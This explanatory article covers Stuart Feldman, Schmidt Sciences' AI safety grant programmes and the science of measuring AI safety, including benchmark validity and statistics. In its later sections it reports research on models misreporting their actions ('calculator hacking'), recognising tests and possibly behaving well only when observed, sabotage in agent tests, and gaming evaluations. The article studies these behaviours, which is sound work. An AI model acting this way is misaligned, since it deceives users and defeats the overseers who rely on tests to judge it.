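# Stuart Feldman and the case for a science of AI safety measurement

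## Who Stuart Feldman is and what he has said about AI safety

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through error, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Some people in the field argue that it must first solve a more basic problem, which is that nobody can measure with much confidence how safe a given system is, so nobody can tell which precautions work. If they are right, someone has to pay for developing the missing methods, and philanthropies are an obvious candidate. Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, has taken up this argument and made grants based on it. Stuart Feldman, a computer scientist, is its president and chief scientist.

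Feldman has stated only a small part of the argument himself. He has said publicly that AI safety has gaps, that closing them is urgent, and that the field needs a scientific foundation. He is not known to have explained publicly what is wrong with existing tests or what a good one would look like. Those details appear in unsigned documents that Schmidt Sciences issued under his leadership, chiefly its 2024 and 2026 research agendas. As the foundation's president, he presumably agrees with these documents, at least in outline, but that does not mean he wrote them.

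### Career

Feldman studied astrophysics at Princeton and took a doctorate in applied mathematics at MIT in 1973, with a thesis on galaxies. He then joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where he wrote Make, a tool that programmers still use to rebuild software after they change it. He won the 2003 Software System Award of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, for Make, and was the society's president from 2006 to 2008. After posts at IBM and Google, he became chief scientist of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He and Elizabeth Young McNally took over as its co-chief executives in August 2023, according to Axios' *First look* (2023). When the Schmidts announced Schmidt Sciences, the new organisation described itself as an outgrowth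 of the science work at Schmidt Futures, with Feldman in charge.

His official Schmidt Sciences biography, *Stuart Feldman*, credits him with fellowship programmes, shared research platforms and large projects meant to change how scientists work. It does not mention AI. He came to AI safety as a toolmaker and research administrator.

### Five terms

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For example, a company might write 500 dangerous requests, put them to several chatbots and score each chatbot by the share it refuses. Three things can go wrong with a benchmark like this.

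Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A chatbot might score high on a safety benchmark by refusing every request that contains the word "poison", including a worried parent's, in which case the score reflects sensitivity to vocabulary. Predictive validity is the degree to which test results forecast behaviour in real use. The benchmark has it only if the chatbots that refuse most in the test also do less harm when the public uses them. Reproducibility is whether others who repeat a test get the same result. Here it also includes replication with new data, such as 500 freshly written requests.

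These demands are stricter than the ones early benchmarks had to meet. *Validating Claims About AI*, from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the example of ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. Researchers treated ImageNet scores as a sign of general progress, which worked fairly well because methods that did better on benchmarks also tended to produce better models for other tasks. A claim that a system is safe to release needs more support than that. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of safety evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) conclude that benchmarks often fail to predict how systems behave once deployed or to establish the upper limit of what a system can do. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) sets a still higher standard, saying that a mature science of evaluation would need theories about what is being tested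 that yield testable hypotheses, and instruments to test them.

Reproducibility is the only one of the five terms that Feldman has clearly raised in his own public remarks, and he was talking about science in general.

### 2019 to 2022: AI as a scientific instrument

The fullest account of Feldman's thinking comes from an interview about automated experiments, reported in *Private Funder Backs Academies Study to Spur AI-Driven Science* (Thomas, 2019). In 2019 Schmidt Futures paid for a US National Academies study on how AI might plan and steer complex research, and Feldman explained the idea to the American Institute of Physics' policy news service.

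Feldman was interested in workflow engines, software that carries out a procedure step by step and records each step. Clinical trials often use them because regulators and reviewers expect thorough documentation. Most other scientists do not, and Feldman thought that reasonable up to a point, since discovery rewards opportunism. He still expected automated workflows to spread, for two reasons. A university laboratory using them might out-produce an industrial one working by hand. They also force scientists to define their procedure explicitly and can store what Feldman called "far more metadata that will permit replication", meaning information about how the data were produced, such as instrument settings and the order of steps. Without this information, a second team that gets a different answer cannot tell whether the first result was wrong or whether the two teams did different things.

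That argument about sound method would apply to AI testing with little change, but Feldman did not apply it there. In the interview, he discussed AI as a way to run experiments. One of his examples was a spectrograph for the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii, which has 2,400 fibres that astronomers can point at different targets. The problem is deciding when each fibre should move to another target. The published account does not discuss whether the AI making such decisions is safe or how anyone would test it. Even replication was a secondary point, mentioned as a benefit to researchers alongside greater efficiency and larger experiments.

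His slides from a few months later are consistent with this. In *Schmidt Futures*, a presentation to a National Academies board on research data, Feldman (2020) listed six projects under AI-accelerated science, in fields from antibiotics to climate modelling, but no programme on AI safety. The project closest to a concern with measurement was a planned climate modelling institute, based on the thesis that work on hard scientific problems could make climate forecasts more credible. That is also a question of predictive validity, though about climate rather than AI safety.

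In January 2022 Schmidt Futures (2022) announced four university centres where professional engineers would write software for scientists. Feldman said the centres would support longer-lived platforms and encourage "best practices in open science". Again, he discussed the tools researchers depend on and did not mention testing AI systems for danger.

### 2025 and 2026: AI as the thing under test

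Feldman's most direct public statement on AI safety is three sentences in a Schmidt Sciences press release of 11 February 2025, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*. The release announced the first grants of a programme to develop methods for testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Feldman said that "addressing these gaps now is essential" for future AI systems to be safe and trustworthy. He called the programme "a movement to energize the scientific community into action" and said that "building the foundation of AI safety science" would ensure that AI serves humanity responsibly and equitably.

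Feldman did not name the gaps. An unsigned passage earlier in the Schmidt Sciences release listed three shortcomings: current safety benchmarks are limited, funding falls far short of what future risks require, and university researchers lack the resources to contribute. Feldman probably meant these, and if so, he endorsed the complaint about benchmarks. But the other two shortcomings concern money and access, and someone could want more computing power for academics without holding any view on construct validity.

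"Foundation" is also a broad term that could mean a theory of measurement, an understanding of how models work inside, or a body of professional researchers in the field. The remark about energising scientists supports the last meaning at least as strongly as the first. Press-release quotations are a weak guide to a person's detailed views, since communications staff often help write them. Still, the statement shows that Feldman publicly backed the programme, treated AI safety as a matter for science, and thought the work was urgent.

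In his signed letter in Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report*, Feldman lists "implementing a Science of Trustworthy AI program" among the milestones of the foundation's first two years, alongside a new system of observatories and new support for scientists at pivotal moments in their careers. Science of Trustworthy AI is the foundation's current name for its AI safety work. Feldman doesn't argue for the programme in the letter or describe what its grantees were to measure. Most of the letter is about the pressures on science as a whole and the value of backing good researchers over the long term.

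Feldman might have said more about AI safety in a public lecture at Oxford's Sheldonian Theatre on 17 June 2026. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Schmidt AI in Science Annual Lecture 2026* gives the title as "Steering the Disruption: AI's Transformation of Science and the Role of Philanthropy". The abstract set out two aims for scientists, to use AI to speed up genuine discovery and to preserve "the rigor and authority that give science its credibility". This refers to the rigour of research done with AI, which borders on AI testing because a laboratory that relies on a model needs to know when the model is wrong. However, the abstract doesn't mention safety evaluations or benchmarks. It is also written in the third person, and Feldman may not have drafted it.

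The University of Oxford decided not to live stream the lecture and promised to post a recording afterwards. No recording or written report has surfaced, so it is unclear whether Feldman discussed AI safety.

No interview has surfaced, either, in which Feldman discusses how to test AI systems. Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates*, the foundation's own list of announcements and press coverage, runs to October 2026 and has no item whose title suggests one. This is weak evidence about his views, because heads of foundations do much of their talking in private. Schmidt Sciences also planned at least one gathering of its AI safety grantees, in California in 2025, where the subject would almost certainly have come up. The lack of interviews is better evidence that his public role has been to sponsor the argument while others make it.

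### The other voices at Schmidt Sciences

Three other people connected with the foundation made statements in 2025 that could be mistaken for Feldman's. Two of them appear beside him in the February release. Eric Schmidt, the co-founder, warned that AI systems may "act in ways that contradict human values and interests", but added that this was not inevitable. He was discussing how the systems behave and did not address the quality of the tests. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI Safety Science programme at the time, said that philanthropy, commercial AI laboratories and government all underfund the science of AI safety.

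The third is Mark Greaves, who headed the foundation's work on AI and advanced computing. On 30 July 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced that it was joining a public-private coalition to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Greaves called alignment "the great scientific challenge of our time" and said meeting it would take the kind of creativity behind earlier scientific revolutions. He came closer than the others to describing AI safety as a scientific undertaking of historic size, but he too said nothing specific about measurement in that remark.

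The February release's most important sentence for the measurement argument calls current safety benchmarks limited. It has no named speaker, so it is a statement by Schmidt Sciences as an institution, not by Feldman. The foundation's programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, is also unsigned. It calls for ways to oversee AI systems when people cannot directly judge whether an answer is correct or safe. Olawale Salaudeen, a fellow in residence at the foundation's AI institute, has worked on the testing problem under his own name, but his work is not a statement by Feldman either. He was among the specialists looking for better tests in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026). They began with the fact that a model could solve a complex differential equation and still wrongly rank 2.11 above 2.9.

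### Does the programme grow out of his earlier work?

What follows is an inference that the foundation's interest in measurement is connected to the software that made Feldman, its president, well known. He has not drawn that connection in any public statement found so far.

Make grew out of Feldman's work on a program that helped calibrate a device for measuring the thickness of thin films. In *Interview with Stu Feldman, 9-20-89* (1989), an oral history of his Bell Labs years, he recalled rewriting the program. The original was slow and gave bad answers, and he could see why from its algorithm. His replacement ran to several thousand lines, and he kept making the same mistake with it. A computer runs a compiled version of a program, which is the source code translated into machine instructions. Feldman would correct an error in the source code, forget to compile the change, and then hunt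 for a fault he had already fixed. He called this "debugging a correct program". One day a colleague, Steve Johnson, stormed in after losing a whole morning the same way, and Feldman started sketching a remedy on the board.

Make solved this by having the programmer write down once which files depend on which others. It then compares the times at which the files last changed and rebuilds any file that is older than something it depends on. The written list also records explicitly how to produce the finished program, which is close to what Feldman praised in automated workflows more than forty years later. The programmer's original problem also resembles the validity problem, because the programmer was drawing conclusions about one object while observing another, much as a tester does when measuring a chatbot's vocabulary and reporting on its safety.

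Feldman's account of his career supports this reading only modestly. When the interviewer asked in 1989 whether a theme ran through his work, he answered "glue", and explained that he had spent his time "pasting over errors of other people and connecting up tools". Make, he said, "was only supposed to solve my problem". The 2019 interview offers stronger support, because in it he argued for better records on the ground that they allow replication. But it took place more than five years before the first AI safety grants, and by then Belinsky was running the foundation's programme and Greaves was overseeing the wider field. Their judgement, or that of the researchers they consulted, could explain the emphasis on testing even if Make had no influence on it.

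## Why current safety tests fall short and what a sound test needs

Schmidt Sciences set out its technical argument in *SAFE-AI*, a draft research agenda dated September 2024. It is mostly a list of research questions. Near the start, the foundation concedes that "AI safety" has no agreed definition, so nobody has a settled list of properties to test for.

According to the draft, the scientific basis of existing safety benchmarks is rarely clear, better models soon surpass them, and developers decide "only by intuition" what result on a capability test should count as too high.

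Models quickly surpass tests, at least tests of knowledge. By January 2026 models were scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors. These groups had responded by writing a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. Google's Gemini 3 then scored 48.4% on it, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Similarly, a safety benchmark that every model passes can no longer show which model is safer.

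The complaint about thresholds seems more serious. Suppose a company promises extra precautions for any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking skill. That threshold means little unless someone knows how much more damage a model scoring 55% could do than one scoring 45%.

### Putting numbers on a test result

Schmidt Sciences asks whether statistics, theoretical computer science or metrology (the science of measurement) could supply "quantifiable levels of assurance". Researchers can already guarantee some simple properties, for example that small changes to an image won't alter a classifier's answer, but they can't yet guarantee complex safety properties. They can, however, already use ordinary statistics to work out how strong a conclusion a benchmark score supports.

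If a model answers 90% of 500 questions correctly, and the questions are independent draws from a much larger pool, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error is the typical gap between such a score and the score on the whole pool. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, ±2.6 points, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 87.4% to 92.6%. A second model that scores 92% may therefore be no better. If the two models answered separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 2-point lead.

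Giving both models the same 500 questions can make the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which their results differ help show which is better. Suppose the rival gets 12 questions right that the first model misses, and misses 2 that the first gets right. The lead is still ten questions, but its standard error falls to about 0.7 points, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time. If the models instead differ on 60 questions, with the rival right on 35 and the first model right on 25, the same ten-question lead could easily be noise.

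The standard error depends on whether the questions are independent. If the 500 questions are really 100 questions in five wordings each, and a model that fails one wording fails them all, the tester has only 100 pieces of evidence and a standard error of 3 points.

Some benchmark developers now check for this kind of noise. For *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark on materials research, the developers resampled the questions 10,000 times and recomputed the ranking of five models each time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of the resamples, so its lead probably doesn't depend on which questions they picked. Resampling can't show, however, whether the questions resemble the work of a materials laboratory.

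Rare failures are harder to test for. If a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate p is about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^1000, is 5%. For a product with 10 million uses a day, the real number of failures might be zero, but the test can't rule out about 30,000 a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about 3 million clean trials.

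Even the 0.3% holds only if the trials resemble real use, which no formula can ensure. This problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people train or test a system and those in which they use it. On its programme page, Schmidt Sciences lists distribution shift, long interactions and the use of tools such as web browsers among the situations where tests fail just when people need them.

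### Contamination, small models and AI graders

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from many sources, which can easily include published benchmarks. The model may then score well from memory. Someone with access to the training data can search for exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find, and Schmidt Sciences asks how to detect test prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Someone without that access can write new questions and see whether the score drops, but this works only if the new questions are as difficult as the originals.

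Another question in the draft is whether results transfer from small models to large ones. Experiments on small models are cheaper, and researchers can inspect models whose developers publish the weights. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws", curves that relate a model's performance to its size or the computing power used to train it, and the foundation wants to know whether such curves can be extended to safety with confidence. A curve fitted to small models may fail to predict a dangerous ability that appears only in large ones.

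The foundation thinks AI systems are so varied and change so fast that only automated testing can keep up, which often means using one model to grade another. Graders can be biased, but testers can check them. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave around people at home, compared an AI grader with three human annotators. The grader matched the human majority on about 90% of the sampled items, with a kappa of about 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with one another about as well. This is decent evidence that the grader is reliable on the sampled answers, but a model trained to score well with the grader might produce a different kind of answer.

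Schmidt Sciences hoped that a better understanding of how training shapes behaviour would lead to methods for making benchmarks. Such methods should remain useful longer than any one benchmark. Some of the techniques they need already exist. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, covers adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on how the test-taker has done so far. A stronger model gets harder questions, if the test has enough of them.

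### Construct validity

Schmidt Sciences' next agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), gives three criteria for an evaluation. The evaluation should measure a meaningful safety property that nobody can observe directly (construct validity), predict behaviour in deployment (predictive validity), and stay informative when developers train against it.

A test lacks construct validity when a system can score well without having the property the test is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves International Math Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reason about mathematics at the level of a human expert, which also takes common sense and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.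 The second claim needs far more support because it is further from what the test measured.

A recent Google benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar gap between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who uses a single-try score to measure reliability.

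These figures have two limitations. The test measures elementary competence, and miscounting mugs does not make a model dangerous. The failure rates are also probably higher than they would be on randomly chosen easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Salaudeen and colleagues list several checks for construct validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. A test's score should rise and fall with other measures of the same property, and it should separate that property from others that could be mistaken for it. The *LUDIUS* developers ran a check of the second kind. One part of their benchmark gives the robot explicit house rules and is meant to measure whether it follows them. A model might pass because the rules match ordinary manners, so the developers reversed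 the rules. Of the 57 passes under the original rules, 56 were still passes under the reversed ones. A safety tester could do much the same with a refusal benchmark by adding harmless requests that sound dangerous and dangerous ones that sound harmless.

### Predictive validity

A test can measure the right property and still give a poor forecast. Testers often pick prompts because they are difficult or hostile, and the failure rate on such prompts doesn't show how often a model will fail for ordinary users. The best evidence that a test predicts well comes from recording a forecast in advance and later comparing it with what happened.

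In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether they could forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used these rates as forecasts. After the newer model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Three of the comparisons were retrospective, but for GPT-5.4 they froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

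When a misbehaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for an older kind of test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, which they think engineers can fix.

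I think the misses, including a forecast that was 21 times too low, make the method more credible, because an ordinary benchmark score contains no forecast to check. But the same grader produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so both leave out any misbehaviour it can't detect. Outsiders also don't have OpenAI's conversations. When the team used a public collection of older chats instead, it correctly guessed which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time. The method can also miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

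### Evaluation awareness

Forecasts can also fail because the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py.

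In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found the same ability in 12 models from several developers. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models.

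The study also illustrates how hard these systems are to measure. Every model the team checked rated real conversations with one Claude model as more natural than those with other models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Questions that brought out the ability to recognise a test in one model family could work poorly on another, which is a small piece of evidence against assuming that results transfer. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they behave differently as a result.

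If models do behave differently in tests, the tests could understate or exaggerate the danger. A model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Artificial tests can therefore exaggerate a danger, but because both changes were made together, it is hard to know how much each contributed.

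One simple check is to count how often a model says that it is in a test. The developer of the Beam model did this for *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and found that, apart from tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, the rate in its safety tests was in line with the rate on real prompts. This result is only mildly reassuring, because Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six openly available models and found that their internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones, while at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs gave no sign of it. The internal signal also poorly predicted which prompts would draw a comment. The absence of comments is therefore very weak evidence that a model has not distinguished a test from real use. When a model does comment often, testers may have to give up, and Heidari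 and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for this reason.

Better evidence would show that models behave the same way in tests as in use. Replaying real conversations helps with this. When Williams and colleagues did so, all three of their measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is the effect of training or selecting a system to score well on a test, which can raise the score without improving the property being measured. Selection alone can do this. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all equally safe, each with a true score of 90% on the 500-question test described earlier. Chance will typically move each measured score by about 1.3 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show about 92.5% on average. If the developer releases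 that version, it will report an improvement of about 2.5 points even though the version is no safer than the others.

Training against a test can do more damage, because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score. Schmidt Sciences worries in its 2026 agenda that a model may learn a stand-in for the intended goal, such as "passing evals" instead of "being safe". The two goals lead to the same behaviour on the test but different behaviour elsewhere. Evaluation awareness makes this worse, because a model that can recognise a test can score well by behaving well only during tests. A model trained against an AI grader may also learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

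Someone has to put a test under this pressure to show that it survives. A developer could train a model hard against the test, then have other people write new questions, preferably in a different format, and see whether the gain carries over. Keeping questions secret also helps. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about 20% of them. But outsiders can't inspect the rest, which matters because Google researchers built the test and the leaderboard includes Google's models. Developers can also still select on the hidden questions by repeatedly submitting models and keeping the best one.

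Schmidt Sciences wants clear standards for when such evidence justifies relying on a test when deciding on a release, including what findings would show that relying on it was a mistake. It poses this as an open question, along with how to estimate failures too rare to turn up in any finite test.

### The wider scholarly case

Many academics share the concern. A systematic review of 52 studies in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) identified construct validity as a key challenge. Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long faced. They also argue that social science methods would let people with different perspectives join the debate about what to measure.

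Salaudeen and colleagues go beyond the foundation's three properties by adding consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. An accurate test can still do harm, for example if an emphasis on Olympiad problems draws researchers away from other kinds of reasoning. They are also more forgiving, because they judge the claim along with the test. A benchmark that can't establish "this system is safe" may still support a narrower claim, such as how often the system gives harmful answers to a particular set of medical questions. This seems right to me, and it means that weak tests still have some use if people base only modest claims on them.

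In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Laura Weidinger, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues put more weight on what happens after release. They draw on the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs. For example, a US database of reported side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which testing before release had little chance of catching. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. The researchers want similar monitoring for AI, with the results fed back into earlier tests.

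They also want testers to study people along with models. Whether a chatbot spreads misinformation depends on whether its statements are false, whether readers believe them and how they spread. A benchmark of outputs can test only whether the statements are false. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. The Schmidt agendas include questions about real users and long interactions, but these are mostly technical questions about how models behave.

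Institutions and money are the other big difference. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* credits much of the progress in car and drug safety to public agencies with the resources to run large tests and the power to enforce standards. Running one broad set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though two companies waived their charges, and used 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones.

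These papers are not fully independent of one another or of the foundation. Angelina Wang is an author of the Salaudeen, Weidinger and Wallach papers. Salaudeen is an author of the first two and a fellow in residence at the foundation's AI institute, and the 2026 agenda cites his work on construct validity. The papers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

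## How Schmidt Sciences turned the argument into grants

In 2024, Schmidt Sciences began offering grants for better ways to measure AI safety. By 2026, it was also warning applicants that a proposal for a new benchmark was unlikely to be funded without an argument for the benchmark's validity. These terms appear in its unsigned research agendas and its calls for proposals.

### What the 2024 agenda left out

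The 2024 draft agenda excluded five kinds of research that many people would count as AI safety work, including red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave. Schmidt Sciences classed red-teaming as "good and important engineering advances" rather than basic science. That fits the measurement argument, because a successful attack proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is or whether the next model will have it too.

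The foundation called ethics, policy and governance "hugely important" but left them to separate grants from itself and other funders. It also excluded conventional formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. It did so because it doubted that anyone could yet prove interesting safety properties of the largest models this way, and because ARIA, a British government agency, already planned to fund the attempt. It made an exception for certified robustness, the kind of guarantee already available for image classifiers.

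The foundation also excluded new methods for making models safer, such as better fine-tuning. It gave no direct reason, but it seems to have wanted measurement first, since it expected such methods to matter "in later stages of the program" and asked applicants to keep in mind how they might fix the problems their tests uncovered.

The agenda excluded catastrophic risk without giving a reason. That category included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or acquire resources. The applied part of the agenda called instead for tests of everyday failures that keep language models out of schools and hospitals, including problems with accuracy, privacy and deception.

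### The first 27 projects

The first grants, in February 2025, came to about $10 million for 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied computing power, and OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models. Schmidt Sciences named three of the grantees in its announcement: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned that it could cause human extinction; Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology. People with such different views can probably agree more easily on a programme about measurement than on one that assumes a particular level of danger.

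The foundation did not apply its exclusions strictly. Its agenda had listed cyber-security capabilities among the catastrophic risks it would not fund, but one of the 27 projects was to assess whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. Agents are models that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Schmidt Sciences says the project, led by Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, would produce two sets of benchmarks on whether agents can break into websites and online services. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, from the university's Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, describes Kang's project and the university's other one. In that project, Li was to build a test environment with "advanced red teaming algorithms", partly to find out how much access to a model testers need.

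Both projects are still about testing, but others had moved partway towards fixing problems. At least six of the 27 project titles on the Schmidt Sciences programme page mention guardrails, defences, or reducing or eliminating some harm. The agenda had allowed for a little of this work.

### The 2025 call on reasoning models

The next call, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), was about models that reason at length before answering. "Inference-time compute" is the computing power a model uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the power used to train it. The foundation expected this extra reasoning to bring new kinds of failure and new opportunities for safeguards. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning could reveal signs of trouble, but only if that text reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

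Grants were for up to $500,000 over 12 to 18 months, with overheads capped at 10%. Applicants had about seven weeks to submit a 500-word outline, and the foundation invited some of them to write a full proposal.

The call invited researchers to show that "recently surfaced problems" could be replicated. No other call comes as close to the concern about replication that Feldman voiced in 2019, though nothing shows that he helped write it. But the selection criteria included the novelty of the research and the applicant's track record, and not replication, so a team that proposed to repeat someone else's experiment would have been at a disadvantage. None of the 20 funded projects has "replication" in its title, although some may involve replication.

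The call also widened the programme. Its stated goal was now to test, evaluate and improve the safety of language models, and it welcomed "targeted interventions that actively enhance model safety". Judging by their titles, nearly half of the 20 projects aim to improve how models behave or reason. Aylin Caliskan received one of the grants, worth $300,000, to study when language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

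### How the scope changed by 2026

The 2026 agenda has three aims, and measurement is only part of the second. The first aim is to understand and forecast misalignment, in which a model learns to pursue something other than what its developers or users intended. The second combines better evaluations with interventions that change what a model learns, not just what it says. The third covers both the oversight of systems that outperform the people supervising them and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

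Schmidt Sciences mentions debate as one oversight method. Two models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner, in the hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than solving the problem. Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers by checking how often the judge chooses correctly. They then have to argue that the success rate will hold on questions where nobody knows the answer, which is a problem of predictive validity. Interventions such as debate need sound tests too, so the wider programme still relies on the original argument.

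Neither the 2026 agenda nor the accompanying call explains why the scope changed. The 2024 remark about "later stages" suggests that the foundation had planned at least part of the expansion. In 2026 the foundation argued that current training methods often improve a model's surface behaviour without making it reliable in new situations. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't explain why the foundation was ready to do so in 2026 and not in 2024. Feldman is not known to have explained the change either.

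The foundation also changed its exclusions. Instead of a general ban on catastrophic risk, it now rules out direct tests of dangerous capabilities that require a security clearance or access to dangerous materials. It will not fund work to discover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) unless the work is connected to the fundamental science of robustness. It still excludes policy work and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Projects solely about interpretability, the study of how models work inside, have a separate programme.

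Because of the measurement argument, the foundation also won't fund general capability tests with no clear link to a safety property or a decision threshold. A test showing that one model writes better code than another would not qualify unless the researchers could say what people concerned with safety should do differently as a result.

### A validity argument as the price of entry

The 2026 call offered much larger grants, lasting one to three years. One tier offered up to $1 million, and the other $1 million to $5 million or more. A single $5 million grant would equal half the first round's total funding. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in the larger, more ambitious projects and preferred collaborations between several laboratories.

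Winners could also get computing power, credits for commercial models, and help from professional software engineers through the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software. Feldman had helped to announce this network of university centres in 2022, and it is the most concrete link between his earlier work on scientific tools and the safety programme.

The call lists common reasons why proposals are not competitive. One is suggesting tools, benchmarks or evaluations "without a credible validity argument", with construct validity, predictive validity and robustness under optimization pressure as examples. In 2024 the foundation had asked researchers to find out what makes a benchmark good, and it now expected anyone proposing a benchmark to explain what made theirs good.

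Suppose a team asks for $800,000 to test whether AI agents leak confidential information. It plans to write 1,000 office tasks, run ten agents on them, and rank the agents by how rarely they leak. This proposal would probably be rejected, because the team has given no reason to think the ranking reflects what the agents would do in a real office.

Construct validity is the easiest part to fix. An agent that crashes before it opens the confidential file, or that refuses to send any email, leaks nothing and would get the top score. The team could count leaks only in tasks where the agent opened the file, and add tasks where the agent should share it.

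To test predictive validity, the team needs a forecast that could be wrong. It might find a company that is about to adopt some of these agents, write down the expected leak rates in advance, and count the real leaks afterwards. The team would need data from many sessions, because if an agent leaks in one session out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of containing no leaks. A sample of 50,000 would contain about 50, give or take 7, which is enough to expose a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two.

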